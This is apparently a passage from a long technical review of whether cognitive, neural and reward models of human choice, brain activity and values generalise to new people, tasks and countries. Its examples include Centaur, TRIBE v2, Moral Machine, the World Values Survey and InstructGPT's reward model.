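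The researchers tested whether the person's own transcript mattered by replacing it with a stranger's or removing it. For trade-off tasks, the loss was 0.790 with the person's own transcript, 0.858 with a stranger's and 0.889 with none, which means the model typically gave the person's actual choice a probability of about 0.45, 0.42 and 0.41. The loss was also lowest with the person's own transcript in the other three categories.

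These averages combine near and distant tasks, whose results differ greatly. The next table shows how much the loss fell when the model received the person's own transcript instead of a stranger's.

| Category of the target task | Transcript from the same task | From another task in the category | From another category |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bandit | 0.042 | 0.028 | 0.002 |
| Trade-off | 0.130 | 0.075 | 0.002 |
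| Structure | 0.014 | 0.004 | 0.000 |
| Social | 0.121 | 0.036 | 0.005 |

Someone's choices in one bandit task help predict their choices in another, but are almost no help in predicting how that person will divide money. The differences in the last column could be due to chance, since retraining the model with different random seeds changed some scores by as much.

Cross-Centaur beat Centaur by 0.04 to 0.08 even when the transcript came from another category, a result that Asano and colleagues stress. (Their Centaur is a smaller model that they trained themselves on Psych-101.) But Cross-Centaur did almost as well with another person's transcript, so nearly all of the improvement must come from training on these twelve tasks rather than from information about the person. Its internal states separated people by how much risk they took with cards, as described earlier, but this seems to have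 had little effect on its predictions.

The gains are also small partly because of how they are measured. When the model predicts someone's tenth choice in the target task, it already has their first nine, with or without a transcript from another task. The transcript should therefore help most with the first few choices, and averaging over the whole task makes its effect look smaller.

When the researchers removed the target task from Cross-Centaur's training, the model beat Centaur on nine tasks and lost on three, with an average gain of only 0.006. Its gains for new people on familiar tasks ranged from 0.03 to 0.08 when the researchers grouped the results by category, but a separate breakdown by individual task gives an average gain of about 0.006. It is therefore unclear from the paper's scores how much of the benefit disappears when the task is new.

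Cross-Centaur's predictions also varied less than people's behaviour did. In a two-option bandit task, its predictions of each person's regret (how far their earnings fell short of the best option's) had a correlation of 0.84 with actual regret but covered a narrower range. Asano and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning may concentrate a model's predictions on typical behaviour.

Good predictions normally vary less than the results, because part of what each person does is unpredictable. If predictions are the best possible guesses and have a correlation of 0.84 with the results, their standard deviation should be 0.84 times that of the results. This narrower spread becomes a problem when researchers treat the predictions as a simulated population, because that population would contain too few people who do very badly or very well.

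### The same parameter in three tasks

A person could have a stable learning rate even if a language model fails to detect it. Eckstein, Master and colleagues (2022) examined the parameters directly in *The interpretation of computational model parameters depends on the context*. They gave 291 people aged 8 to 30 three learning tasks in one session and fitted the data from each task with the model that described them best.

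In the butterfly task, participants used sometimes misleading feedback to learn which of two flowers each of four butterflies preferred. In the box task, they looked for a coin in one of two boxes, and the better box changed without warning. In the button task, they learned which of three buttons went with each picture, and the feedback was always accurate.

The same people did the butterfly, box and button tasks on the same day, and their average learning rates for good outcomes were 0.22, 0.77 and 0.07 respectively. At those rates, a reward of 1 would raise an option's value from 0.5 to 0.61, 0.89 and 0.54. All the parameters that the researchers compared varied more between tasks than between people.

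The demands of the tasks explain some of this. The wrong box never contained a coin, so finding a coin proved that the box was currently the right one, and it made sense to learn quickly. The models also differed, because the one for the button task has a separate component for working memory, which can account for fast learning without a high learning rate.

Such differences are a serious problem for a hierarchical model fitted to one task and applied to another. In the box task, the learning rate for good outcomes had a standard deviation of 0.11 across people. The average learning rate from the butterfly task would therefore fall five standard deviations below the mean of a population distribution fitted to the box task. Recruiting more people for the box task would not help, because the distribution would still describe learning in that task.

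A parameter could still be a lasting trait if the people with the highest values in one task also had the highest in another. After adjusting for age, Eckstein and colleagues found some evidence of this for two parameters. People whose choices were one standard deviation noisier than average in the butterfly task were 0.28 standard deviations noisier in the box task and 0.19 in the button task. For the learning rate from good outcomes, the corresponding figures were 0.13 and 0.23. Neither parameter carried over between the box and button tasks, which had less in common with each other than either had with the butterfly task. This resembles the pattern in Cross-Centaur, where a person's choices were informative about similar tasks but hardly at all about different ones.

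Learning rates from bad outcomes did not carry over between the box and button tasks, and were slightly negatively related. In the box task they were lowest at about 13 to 15, while in the button task they rose from childhood into early adulthood. A researcher who used only one of these tasks could therefore reach a conclusion about adolescents that does not hold in the other.

The likely reason is that bad outcomes meant different things in the two tasks. Even the right box was empty a quarter of the time, so participants did better if they didn't react strongly to an empty box. In the button task, a bad outcome always meant a wrong answer, and participants did better if they learned from it quickly.

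Noisy estimates could also make a stable trait look unstable. To check this, Eckstein and colleagues simulated people who each kept the same parameters in all three tasks, and analysed them in the same way as the real participants. In most comparisons, the simulated people's parameters were more strongly related across tasks than the real participants' were, so noise was not the main cause of the weaker relationships in the real data. The check assumes that the fitted models are correct. If real people used strategies that the models leave out, their parameters could look less stable than they are.

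### One utility for six experiments

Parameters can also differ between experiments with little effect on predictions. In *Inverse planning of social interactions in relationships*, Chen, Thomas and colleagues (2026) studied how people interpret others' choices. Their 1,554 participants read short stories about two people who might, for example, share a burrito by taking turns biting it, fetch a knife to divide it, or leave without it. Depending on the experiment, participants judged how much the pair wanted the food, how close their relationship was, or how hard it would have been to get a knife. Four experiments were about food, and two were about other kinds of closeness, such as sleeping under one blanket or sharing an unlocked phone.

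The model assumes that participants expect a pair to choose actions with high utility:

U = w_v × desire × success − w_e × effort − w_d × risk × (1 − intimacy)^γ

"Success" is how fully the action achieves what the pair want, and "risk" is how much it exposes them to each other, as biting the same burrito does. Intimacy runs from 0 to 1, and the exponent γ controls how quickly it reduces the discomfort of a risky action. The three weights w set how much each part counts. A language model listed what else the pair could have done and rated every action. The cognitive model then inferred what would explain the action they took.

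When Chen and colleagues fitted each experiment separately, the weight on desire, w_v, ranged from 2.9 to 9.0, and the weight on risk, w_d, from 0.14 to 4.2. Yet one utility function for all six experiments predicted almost as well. In the two non-food experiments, the correlation between predicted and average human judgements was 0.981 with the shared utility and 0.988 with separate ones. Weights fitted only to the food experiments gave a correlation of 0.977. Across all six experiments, sharing the utility reduced the held-out log-likelihood by only 0.06 per participant.

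The separate weights could differ so much because parameters can compensate for one another, as ρ and β do in the running example. A better test of whether a parameter generalises is therefore to carry its value over to the new task and measure how much worse the predictions become. Chen and colleagues did this only for the utility function. In each experiment, they re-estimated the parameters for how strongly participants draw conclusions and how noisy their answers are. They also had not preregistered the analysis, meaning they had not publicly committed to it before collecting the data.

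Their cross-validation holds out stories, but each participant judged all 16 stories in an experiment, so the same people contributed to both the training and the test data. Applying the food weights to the other stories did involve new participants, because nobody could take part in two experiments. But the high correlations are with averages over many participants, and individual judgements varied much more. Which version of a story people read accounted for between 24% and 50% of the variance in single judgements. The rest was variation among people who had read the same version, and the model makes the same prediction for all of them.

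## Models fitted to brain recordings of a few people

Brain studies tend to have fewer people than choice experiments but far more data on each. In *A foundation model of vision, audition, and language for in-silico neuroscience*, d'Ascoli, Rapin and colleagues (2026) trained TRIBE v2, a model of brain responses to films and speech, on 452 hours of scans from 25 people, four of whom supplied 269 of the hours. Having so few people limits what such studies can show, as it does in studies of choices. Researchers must also work out which parts of two people's brain recordings correspond before they can ask how much the people differ, a step that choice data do not require.

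### Why recordings do not line up

Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) tracks blood oxygen in tens of thousands of small cubes of brain tissue, called voxels. Electroencephalography (EEG) measures voltages through electrodes on the scalp. Brains differ in size and folding, so voxel 5,000 may contain different tissue in the next person. A strong response there therefore doesn't have the same meaning for everyone, unlike a parameter value in the model, such as a ρ of 0.8. Electrode positions also vary between people, because EEG caps sit slightly differently on each head and surgeons place implanted electrodes where the patient's treatment requires.

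Matching the anatomy would not be enough, because people's brains also differ in where and how they represent the same thing. *Meta-learning In-Context Enables Training-Free Cross Subject Brain Decoding* (2026) attributes this to development, individual experience and the brain's ability to reorganise. Suppose one person's voxel 1 responds only to faces and voxel 2 only to houses, while in another person it is the other way round. Researchers could tell from either person's recording which of the two that person was looking at. But if they average the two people voxel by voxel, both voxels respond equally to faces and houses, so the average cannot distinguish them. A hierarchical model of the voxels would shrink both people towards this average.

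### Reaching a new person

One remedy is to translate everyone's responses into a common space. In hyperalignment, which James Haxby and colleagues introduced in 2011, researchers show people the same film or pictures. They arrange person i's responses in a table X_i, with a row for each moment and a column for each voxel, and look for the rotation R_i that minimises

‖X_i R_i − Z‖²

Here Z is a pattern of responses common to the group, and the double bars measure the total distance between the two tables. A rotation in this sense can mix or swap voxels but not stretch the data. In the example above, it would swap the second person's two voxels. A model fitted in the common space then works for anyone whose rotation is known. As d'Ascoli and colleagues point out, the method requires people who have seen the same things. Researchers also have to estimate a newcomer's rotation from material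 not used in the test, to avoid leakage.

TRIBE v2 instead gives each person a separate final layer. Existing AI models turn the video, sound and words into numbers, a shared network combines them, and the personal layer converts the result into predicted activity at 20,484 points on the brain's surface. For new people, d'Ascoli and colleagues start from an average layer, compress it to about 2.6 million adjustable numbers per person and train it with a single pass through the new data. Because training starts at the average and stops early, the estimates stay close to the average, much as they do with shrinkage.

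A third approach trains a network to infer a new person's mapping from examples, without retraining. BrainCoDec, the method in *Meta-learning In-Context Enables Training-Free Cross Subject Brain Decoding*, infers what each voxel responds to separately, from its responses to 200 pictures. It then combines these estimates with the voxels' responses to a new picture to infer what the person saw. The method doesn't require matching people's anatomy or showing them the same pictures. In the main test, the network was trained on three people and had to identify which of 907 pictures a fourth was looking at. It was right 22.7% of the time, compared with 0.1% for guessing. Including the fourth person in the training would have helped only marginally.

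Three people can be enough for this because each supplies thousands of voxels, and every voxel is a separate example of how responses depend on pictures. The test therefore covered many new voxels but only seven new people, three of them from a second dataset recorded on a different scanner. All three remedies also need recordings from the new person, so they correspond to updating a hierarchical model after someone's first few choices rather than predicting the choices of someone for whom there is no data.

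### Predicting purchases and satisfaction

In an early study, *Interpretable Whole-Brain Prediction Analysis with GraphNet*, Grosenick, Klingenberg and colleagues (2011) used fMRI to predict whether people would buy products. Each of 25 people went through 80 products one at a time, seeing the product, then its price, and then choosing whether to buy it. They had $40 to spend, and two of their choices, picked at random, counted for real.

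Each choice came with 186,410 measurements (26,630 voxels at seven moments), but there were only 1,882 choices in total. With so many more weights than choices, countless combinations of weights would fit the data perfectly. The researchers therefore added two penalties to the prediction error. In its basic form, the method minimises

squared error + λ₁ × Σ|b_j| + λ₂ × Σ(b_j − b_k)²

where b_j is the weight on measurement j and the last sum runs over pairs of neighbours. The first penalty sets most weights to exactly zero. The second makes neighbouring weights similar, which may also help the model transfer between people, since a smooth patch of weights tolerates small differences in anatomy.

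The researchers left one person at a time out of the fitting. The variant that eventually did best predicted 85.4% of choices correctly for the people it was fitted to and 72.5% for those left out, where guessing would get 50%. They then tested it on 17 new people, who were scanned in another study more than three years later with different products, and it predicted 69.8% correctly. The 69.8% is the most trustworthy figure, because the researchers chose the best of 81,000 combinations of settings using the same left-out people who supplied the 72.5%. It is still slightly inflated, because it is the highest of nine methods' scores on the new people, the lowest of which was 61.2%.

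Grosenick and colleagues excluded 15 of the original 40 volunteers, including six who bought very little and eight who moved too much in the scanner. They also excluded 7 of the 24 people in the later group. The results therefore don't cover reluctant shoppers. Accuracy also varied among the people left out of the model fitting, with some sign of two peaks, which the researchers took as a hint of different underlying groups.

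The study's predictions also differed from those of a decision model, which needs only the options. Here the researchers had to scan each new person during every purchase, and the scans covered the moment of choice. The result is good evidence that similar brain activity accompanies buying in different people, but not that one person's purchases predict another's.

Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *EEG-Based Brain-LLM Interface for Human Preference Aligned Generation*, decoded judgements closer to those used to train reward models. Ten people each looked at 130 AI-generated pictures made from written prompts and pressed a button to rate each one satisfactory or not. The researchers used two seconds of EEG from just before each button press. Their best classifier, a network pretrained on a large collection of other EEG recordings, identified the rating 80.68% of the time and beat chance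 for all ten people.

However, Zhang and colleagues say that performance without calibration to the individual is still limited, and they give no figure for it. The 80.68% is therefore best read as a measure of generalisation within a person. The researchers also asked for every rating twice and dropped the pictures that got inconsistent answers, which removes many of the hard cases. Some ratings had little to do with taste. One prompt asked for seven ice cubes and three coins, and anyone can see when a picture has the wrong number. A classifier could detect the brain's reaction to such errors and still miss the differences in preference that make people hard to predict.

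### The average brain

TRIBE v2 was tested on a much larger group of new people. During training, one time in ten, the network skipped the personal layers and used a single "unseen subject" layer, which predicted a response without information about whose it was. The researchers then used this layer to predict the responses of 695 people in four other studies, without using any of their data.

They correlated the predictions with each group's average response and, for comparison, each person's recording with the average of the others. In all four studies, the model's predictions matched the average better than most people's recordings did. The gap was widest in data from the Human Connectome Project, a large American brain-imaging programme, where the model's correlation was near 0.4, about twice that of the median person.

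A model can correlate better with the average of many people's recordings than a single person's recording does. Averaging keeps the response people share and removes most of the individual differences and noise, so the model only has to predict the shared response. A single person's recording also contains individual differences and noise, which both lower its correlation with the average.

A model can match the group average better than most individuals do and still predict each individual badly. Suppose its predictions correlate at 0.4 with the average, and one person's recording correlates at 0.2 with the average. If the predictions and the recording share nothing else, they correlate with each other at only 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.08.

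The gap between 0.08 and a perfect score comes partly from noise, which no model could predict, and partly from real differences between people. Comparing predictions with the average can't separate the two. Showing the same person the same film twice would help, because real differences should mostly recur and noise should not.

Some evidence suggests that part of the gap is predictable. When d'Ascoli and colleagues adjusted TRIBE v2 using half of each new person's data, at most an hour, its predictions for individuals improved in every study. The adjusted model's predictions were two to four times as good as those of a simpler linear model fitted to each person from scratch. But the adjustment changed both the shared network and the personal layers, so the model may have adapted to the new study's scanner and films as well as to its people.

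TRIBE v2 does not predict choices either. Its developers say the model treats the brain as a passive observer and leaves out behaviour, which they describe as one of its more fundamental limitations.

### Inferring what the brain rewards

If brain activity shows what people find rewarding, developers might be able to use it to design rewards for AI systems. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (Mineault, Zanichelli and colleagues, 2024) examines a proposal to infer the brain's loss functions (the quantities its learning reduces) and reward functions, then build suitable ones into AI systems. Developers could leave out unwanted drives such as aggression and power-seeking. An AI system would not need an exact copy of human rewards, and the right values for it might differ from ours.

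One way to look for the brain's loss function is to train artificial networks on different objectives and compare their internal activity with brain recordings. The objective of the network that matches best becomes a candidate for the brain's own. Mineault and colleagues conclude that this method can't currently recover the brain's objectives, because networks with different objectives can match the recordings equally well. They cite a comparison in which networks trained to predict the next word and networks trained to translate German into English predicted brain responses to podcasts equally well, even though the listeners spoke only English and were not translating from German. Scores for how well models of vision match the brain had also barely changed in six years. Mineault and colleagues suggest that more discriminating tests, a wider range of models and experiments that intervene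 on the brain might help.

Researchers can also try to infer a person's reward function from the brain's reward signals. Some dopamine neurons respond to the difference between the reward received and the reward expected, which is the r − V in the learning rule described earlier. A difference of 0.5 could mean a reward of 1 when the person expected 0.5, or a reward of 0.5 when they expected 0. Like choices, these signals can therefore fit more than one reward. Mineault and colleagues add that rewards have many components, such as food, sleep and affection. Many of these become less rewarding as a need is met, and they change over a lifetime, so even one person may have no fixed reward function.

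Some later work has used brain signals to train decision models without trying to recover a reward function. Gallo Aquino, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Brain2Model Transfer*, recorded 371 neurons in six epilepsy patients with implanted electrodes. The patients had to remember a target picture, accept it when it appeared and reject any other. The researchers then trained a network on the same task to minimise

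(1 − α) × error on the task + α × mismatch with the patients' brain activity

With α at 0.02, the network got 98.7% of new trials right, compared with 96.7% without the brain data. It did worse with random noise in place of the brain data than with neither. Gallo Aquino and colleagues concede that the benefit could come partly from structured noise in the recordings, which might discourage overfitting. They tried ten values of α, and 0.02 was the best. The task had correct answers, so the network got better at it without learning anything about what the patients valued. The study did not test whether the network could predict new people.

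Zhang and colleagues used their EEG classifier to decide when to retry an image. When it detected dissatisfaction, the system rewrote the prompt and made another picture, up to five times. With GPT-4o's image generator, the share of pictures that people found satisfactory rose from 65% for the first picture to 92%, but extra attempts might have produced much of that gain without any EEG. The image generator did not learn from the EEG signals.

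Donoso (2026), in *A New Strategy for Artificial Intelligence*, proposes that AI systems should. Developers commonly train a chatbot to give answers that a reward model scores highly. Donoso, who works at a neurotechnology company, would have them maximise the average of

r(x, y) + α × B(x, y) − β × log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x))

Here r is the reward model's score for answer y to prompt x, and B is a signal from brain regions involved in valuation. The last term discourages the new system, π, from moving too far from the original, π_ref. Developers couldn't scan someone reading every possible answer, so a second model would have to predict B for most answers. The number of people scanned would limit this second model, just as the number of raters limits a reward model.

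The proposal is theoretical, and it depends on B meaning the same thing in different people. Donoso acknowledges that brain signals vary greatly between people and need aligning. If one rater's signal is twice as strong as another's for the same degree of liking, adding the signals gives that rater twice the influence. Rescaling everyone's signals to the same range would fix this, but it would also erase any real difference in how much the raters cared. The cause of a signal is also ambiguous. The ventral striatum, one of the regions Donoso suggests, responds to expected reward but is also involved in seeking novelty and making an effort, so a strong response might mean only that the answer was a surprise.

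## Tests across countries and on moral choices

In most of the tests described so far, the new people resembled the people the model was fitted to. A harder test uses people from other countries. The model's formula alone may generalise to them, or its parameter values may as well. For example, the utility x^ρ could describe choices in two countries equally well even if a ρ fitted in one gave poor predictions in the other.

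### Patterns found in every country

Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky proposed prospect theory in 1979 to explain choices that expected utility theory could not, such as a strong preference for certainty and a greater willingness to take risks with losses than with gains. Their participants were students and university staff in Israel, Sweden and the United States. In *Replicating patterns of prospect theory for decision under risk* (2020), Ruggeri and a large international team put 17 of the original 20 questions to 4,098 people in 19 countries. A result counted as a replication if it was statistically significant and in the same direction as in 1979.

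With all the countries combined, 94% of the questions replicated. Within single countries, 81% of the results replicated, and the rate ranged from 69% to 94% depending on the country. The country rates are hard to compare because the samples ranged from 111 people in Austria to 327 in Germany. A 58% majority, for example, would be significant in the German sample but not in the Austrian one. The rate varied much more between questions, from 15% to 100%.

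This is good evidence for the form of the theory but weak evidence for any set of parameter values, because majorities of 60% and 90% both count as replications but imply different parameters. Ruggeri found that, for every question, the effect size varied between countries by more than chance would explain, and that 77% of the effects were smaller than in 1979.

Ruggeri, Panin and colleagues (2022), in *The globalizability of temporal discounting*, asked 13,629 people in 61 countries to make hypothetical choices between money now and money later. Americans first chose between $500 now and $550 in a year, and the researchers scaled these amounts to local incomes in other countries.

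They looked for present bias, among other patterns. A person with present bias might prefer $500 now to $550 in a year, but also prefer $550 in two years to $500 in one. No constant yearly discount factor δ can produce both choices, because choosing $500 now requires 500 > 550δ, so δ must be below 0.91, while choosing $550 in two years requires 550δ² > 500δ, so δ must be above 0.91.

Present bias and four other discounting anomalies appeared in every country, so a formula with a constant discount factor mispredicts some people's choices in each one. But 46% of participants showed none of the five, and even the most common, discounting gains more than losses, appeared in only 40%. A formula that included all five anomalies for everyone would also be wrong in every country.

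### Variation between and within countries

The researchers also gave each person a score from 0 to 19, with higher scores for more impatient choices. National averages ran from 7.1 in Japan to 14.1 in Argentina. Yet differences between countries explained at most 20% of the variance in scores, and the rest was among people in the same country.

If 20% of the variance in scores is between countries, knowing someone's country doesn't help much in predicting their score. Using the national average instead of the world average reduces the typical error by about 11%. Suppose two countries' averages differ by one standard deviation of the country averages. If scores are bell-shaped, a random person from the more patient country will be less patient than a random person from the other country 36% of the time.

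However, that 20% is for all the countries together, and some pairs of countries can be much further apart. Predicting Argentines' scores from Japan's average would typically give an error of 7.6 points, compared with 3.0 points using Argentina's own average.

A small share of variance between countries can also dominate the error in an estimate of the world average. Let κ² be the variance between countries and τ² the variance within them, including noise. If researchers pick c countries at random and spread m people evenly across them, then

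variance of the estimated average = κ²/c + τ²/m

If κ² is 0.2 and τ² is 0.8, sampling a thousand people from one country gives a variance of 0.2008. Sampling ten people from each of ten countries gives a variance of 0.028, about a seventh as large, with a tenth as many people.

The national differences in patience seem to be repeatable. Across 76 countries, the national estimates in *Universal time preference* correlate at 0.89 with those from the Global Preferences Survey. But the differences may reflect economic conditions rather than what people value. Ruggeri and colleagues found more discounting where inflation was very high, and taking money now is sensible if it will soon buy less. A discount rate fitted in such a country might therefore fail to predict the same people's choices once prices settle.

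### Learned and described gambles

People can learn what an option pays by trying it or from a description. In *Comparing experience- and description-based economic preferences across 11 countries*, Anlló, Bavard and colleagues (2024) gave 561 people both kinds of choice.

In the learning task, participants chose between abstract pictures and saw what each one paid. In some pairs, one picture paid 10 points 75% of the time and the other did so 25% of the time. In other pairs, the probabilities were the same but the prize was 1 point. The researchers then made new pairs from the same pictures. One combined the 25% chance of 10 points, worth 2.5 points on average, with the 75% chance of 1 point, worth 0.75.

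Participants picked the better option in this pair only 33% of the time. That option had been the worse one in its original pair, so participants had apparently learned how each picture compared with its partner rather than how much it paid. This happened in all 11 countries. When the researchers described the same two gambles in numbers, participants picked the better one about 60% of the time.

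To compare parameters, the researchers let 10 points count as 10 × ν, where ν is between 0 and 1, while 1 point always counts as 1. For the described gambles, the median ν ranged from 0.28 in Chile to 0.62 in Israel. In a choice between a 25% chance of 10 points and a certain 1 point, the gamble is worth 0.25 × 2.8 = 0.7 with Chile's median, so the model favours the certain point. With Israel's median, the gamble is worth 0.25 × 6.2 = 1.55, so the model favours the gamble. The formula is the same in both countries, but a ν from one gives the wrong prediction for a typical person in the other.

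The evidence that ν differed between countries was weak in the learning task (p = 0.066) and fairly strong for the described gambles (p = 0.004). Anlló and colleagues conclude that learning from experience is much more stable across cultures, but the difference between the tasks may be smaller than that suggests. If the p-values come from ordinary F-tests, country accounts for about 3% of the variance in ν in the learning task and 4.5% for the described gambles, and chance alone would produce nearly 2%. Most of the variation in both tasks is among people in the same country.

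The samples may also have made the countries look more alike than they are. Nearly all the participants had a university education, and their average age was 24. In an earlier version of the paper, *Outcome context-dependence is not WEIRD* (2023), the researchers acknowledge that the sample is not diverse enough to show that the learning pattern is universal, and they suggest comparing rural and urban people.

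### Moral judgements from a few answers

Moral choices are closer than choices about points or money to what people usually mean by values. The largest collection comes from the Moral Machine, a website about self-driving cars whose brakes have failed. Visitors decide whether the car should stay on course or swerve, which determines who dies. By October 2017 the site had collected more than 30 million answers from over 3 million people in more than 180 countries. These people chose to visit the site, so they are not a random sample of people in their countries.

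In *A Computational Model of Commonsense Moral Decision Making* (2018), Kim, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues fitted a hierarchical model to some of these answers. The model describes each outcome by 18 features, such as how many of the people saved are old, are doctors or were crossing on a red light. Each respondent has a weight for every feature, and the utility of an outcome is the weighted sum of its features. A logistic rule turns the difference in utility into a probability of swerving. The respondents' weights come from a population distribution, which also describes how the weights vary together.

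A session has only 13 dilemmas, so the researchers fitted the model to each person's first eight answers and predicted the other five. Eight yes-or-no answers can't determine 18 weights, so the model relies on shrinkage and on correlations between weights. Suppose the weights on infants and on pregnant women correlate at 0.8 across people. If someone's weight on infants is one standard deviation above average, the model estimates their weight on pregnant women at 0.8 standard deviations above average, even if none of their eight dilemmas included a pregnant woman.

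Kim and colleagues compared the hierarchical model with one that analysed each person separately and one that gave everyone the same weights. As they increased the number of respondents from 4 to 128, the separate analysis didn't improve, because it used only each person's own data. The model with shared weights did improve, but the hierarchical model was more accurate still because it allowed people to differ.

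The model's predictions were also consistent with response times, which were not used to fit it. The 1,727 American respondents took longer over dilemmas for which the model gave a probability near 50%. But every prediction was for people who had already given eight answers, and the accuracy test pooled all respondents, so it did not show how well weights from one country would predict choices in another.

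In *When Proxy Agents Disagree, Do Humans Mirror?*, Deng, Wang and colleagues (2026) collected much longer records. Each of 200 participants answered yes or no to 300 everyday moral dilemmas. The researchers trained a group model, a language model, on the answers of 120 people, then made a copy for each person and trained it further on about 200 of that person's answers. The individual models predicted each person's held-out answers correctly 63.4% of the time, compared with 60.2% for the group model. They did better than the group model on dilemmas that divided people and slightly worse on the others.

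The researchers also picked dilemmas on which two people's models gave opposite answers, and asked both people to answer them. The pairs disagreed 43% of the time, and 77% of those disagreements were in the direction the models predicted. Both models are right when a pair disagrees as predicted, and exactly one is right when the pair agrees, so the individual models were right about 62% of the time. Fitting a model to 200 of a person's answers therefore gave only a modest improvement over guessing. All the dilemmas and participants came from a single cultural context.

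### People who change their answers

Part of the remaining error comes from people who answer the same question differently on different days. Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, asked people to decide which of two patients should receive the only available kidney. The patients differed in, for example, how many years of life they would gain and how long they had waited. Participants judged 60 pairs in each of up to ten sessions over two weeks, including six pairs that appeared in every session.

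The analysis in the larger of two studies included 52 people. Three of the repeated pairs were easy, and almost everyone agreed about them. Participants gave their own most frequent answer at least 99% of the time on these pairs and between 86% and 88% of the time on the three controversial pairs. Only 5 of the 52 never changed an answer. People in general may change their answers more often, because the researchers excluded 30 other recruits who had completed less than half of the task.

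Someone who gives their usual answer 87% of the time will give the same answer on two occasions only 77% of the time (0.87² + 0.13²). No model could predict that person's next answer with more than 87% accuracy. The individual models of Deng and colleagues were far less accurate than this. The comparison is rough because kidney allocation and everyday dilemmas are different tasks, but it suggests that people's inconsistency was not the main reason for the models' errors.

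Boerstler and colleagues also fitted models to different sets of answers and compared their predictions for every possible pair of patients. The table gives the average percentage of pairs on which two logistic models agreed.

| Models compared | First study | Second study |
|---|---|---|
| Two people, using all their sessions | 79.9 | 77.7 |
| One person, two sessions | 84.8 | 82.7 |
| A fixed rule, two sessions | 90.3 | 89.3 |

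Short records inflate the disagreement within a person in the first two rows, making it look almost as large as the disagreement between people. Each single-session model had at most 60 answers to learn from, while the models of whole people had up to 600. In the third row, the answers came from a simulated person who applied the same rule every time, yet models of two sessions still disagreed on about 10% of pairs. In the second study, this leaves about 7 of the 17 percentage points of disagreement within a person to explain.

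The researchers suggest that people may change how they decide from one session to the next. But a person with constant weights and a logistic choice rule could produce the same result, because they would also waver when two patients were nearly equal. Consistent with this explanation, participants changed their answers more often when their own weights gave the two patients similar scores. They also took longer over answers that departed from their usual choice, which counts against carelessness as the explanation. Collecting more answers will average out the inconsistency if it is random, but it won't stop a model from being out of date a week later if the weights themselves change.

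### Survey answers from other continents

In *Can Language Models Reason about Individualistic Human Values and Preferences?*, Jiang, Sorensen and colleagues (2024) directly tested prediction across regions. They turned the World Values Survey, which asks about topics such as religion, politics, trust and ethics, into a dataset called IndieValueCatalog, which covers about 93,000 people in more than 70 countries. A model receives up to 200 of a person's answers and predicts that person's answers to 39 other questions.

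The researchers kept 800 people out of training and repeated the test with three different sets of 39 questions. They also trained a small language model, Llama 3.1 8B, on other people's answers to the survey. The table shows accuracy when they grouped the possible answers to each question into broad positions, such as agreeing or disagreeing.

| Method | Correct answers (%) |
|---|---|
| Guessing at random | 45.4 |
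| GPT-4o, told nothing about the person | 54.8 |
| GPT-4o, given demographic facts only | 60.3 |
| GPT-4o, given 200 answers | 63.5 |
| Most common answer in the training data | 65.0 |
| Most common answer among the most similar of 1,600 people | 70.4 |
| Most common answer among the most similar of all training people | 73.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, trained on the survey | 74.7 |

Given 200 of a person's answers, OpenAI's GPT-4o did slightly worse than complete pooling, which predicts the most common answer for everyone. Any method claimed to predict individual values should therefore have to beat complete pooling. The trained model beat it by nearly 10 percentage points, so the answers did contain useful information about each person. The similarity method improved by more than 3 points when it could search the whole training set instead of 1,600 people, which is direct evidence that recording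 more people helps to predict new ones.

The test used new people but not new questions, because the model had been trained on other people's answers to all 253 questions in the dataset. The survey also records what people say about their values, which may differ from what they would choose if something were at stake.

Jiang and colleagues trained a separate model on people from each of six continents and tested every model on all six. The models trained on Europe, North America and Asia were the best at predicting people from their own continent. The South American and African models ranked second on their own continents, where the North American model was the best at predicting South Americans and the European model was the best at predicting Africans. Some values evidently carry over between regions, though better between some than others.

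Most of the models predicted people from Oceania well, but the model trained on people from Oceania did poorly everywhere except Oceania and North America. Its training data came only from New Zealanders, whose answers were more alike than those of people from other continents. Such people are easy to predict because the common answer is usually right, but a model trained on them learns little about how people differ. If nearly everyone in the training data gives the same answer about religion, for example, the model can't learn what a different answer would imply about a person's other views. A high score on held-out people from a uniform population may therefore be weak evidence of how well the model will do elsewhere.

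A model trained on people from all six continents matched or beat the regional models in every region. It was 18 percentage points more accurate than the untrained Llama model for South Americans, whom the untrained model had predicted worst, and about 13 points more accurate for people from Oceania, whom the untrained model had predicted best.

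## Reward models tested on new people

If a reward model misjudges people outside its training data, the error can affect everyone who uses a chatbot trained on its scores.

### One score for everyone

Most reward models use the Bradley-Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives each answer a score, and the difference between two scores determines how likely a person is to prefer one answer to the other. If r(x, A) is the score of answer A to prompt x, then

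P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−[r(x, A) − r(x, B)]))

With scores of 2.0 and 1.2, for example, the probability is 0.69. This is the logistic rule from the running example, with scores in place of utilities and β fixed at 1. Only the differences between scores matter, so adding 10 to every score would not change the predictions. To produce the scores, developers modify a language model to output a single number and train it to maximise the log-likelihood of the recorded comparisons.

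The formula has no term for the person judging. Suppose half of all raters always prefer short answers and the other half always prefer long ones. The best fit gives both kinds of answer the same score and predicts a 50% chance that a rater will prefer the short one, as it would if every rater were indifferent.

### InstructGPT's labellers

OpenAI used a shared reward model of this kind in 2022 to train InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) reports that about 40 contractors ranked between four and nine answers to each of some 33,000 prompts. Ranking four answers gives 6 pairs and ranking nine gives 36, so a few dozen people supplied hundreds of thousands of comparisons. Because pairs from the same ranking are strongly correlated, the model overfitted in a single pass through the data when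 the researchers treated each pair as a separate data point. They therefore processed all the pairs from a prompt together.

The labellers were divided into five groups, and a reward model was trained on four groups and tested on the fifth. This was repeated so that each group was left out once. The models predicted 72.4% of preferences correctly for labellers in the training groups and 69.6% for those left out.

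Labellers agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. This limits how accurate any shared model could be, but the limit depends on how the disagreement is spread across pairs. If every pair were equally contentious, about 84% of labellers would take the majority side on each (0.84² + 0.16² is about 0.73), so a model that always predicted the majority view would be right 84% of the time. If labellers were instead unanimous on 45% of the pairs and evenly split on the rest, they would agree just as often, but no shared model could be right more than 73% of the time. The 69.6% accuracy could therefore be close to the limit or well below it.

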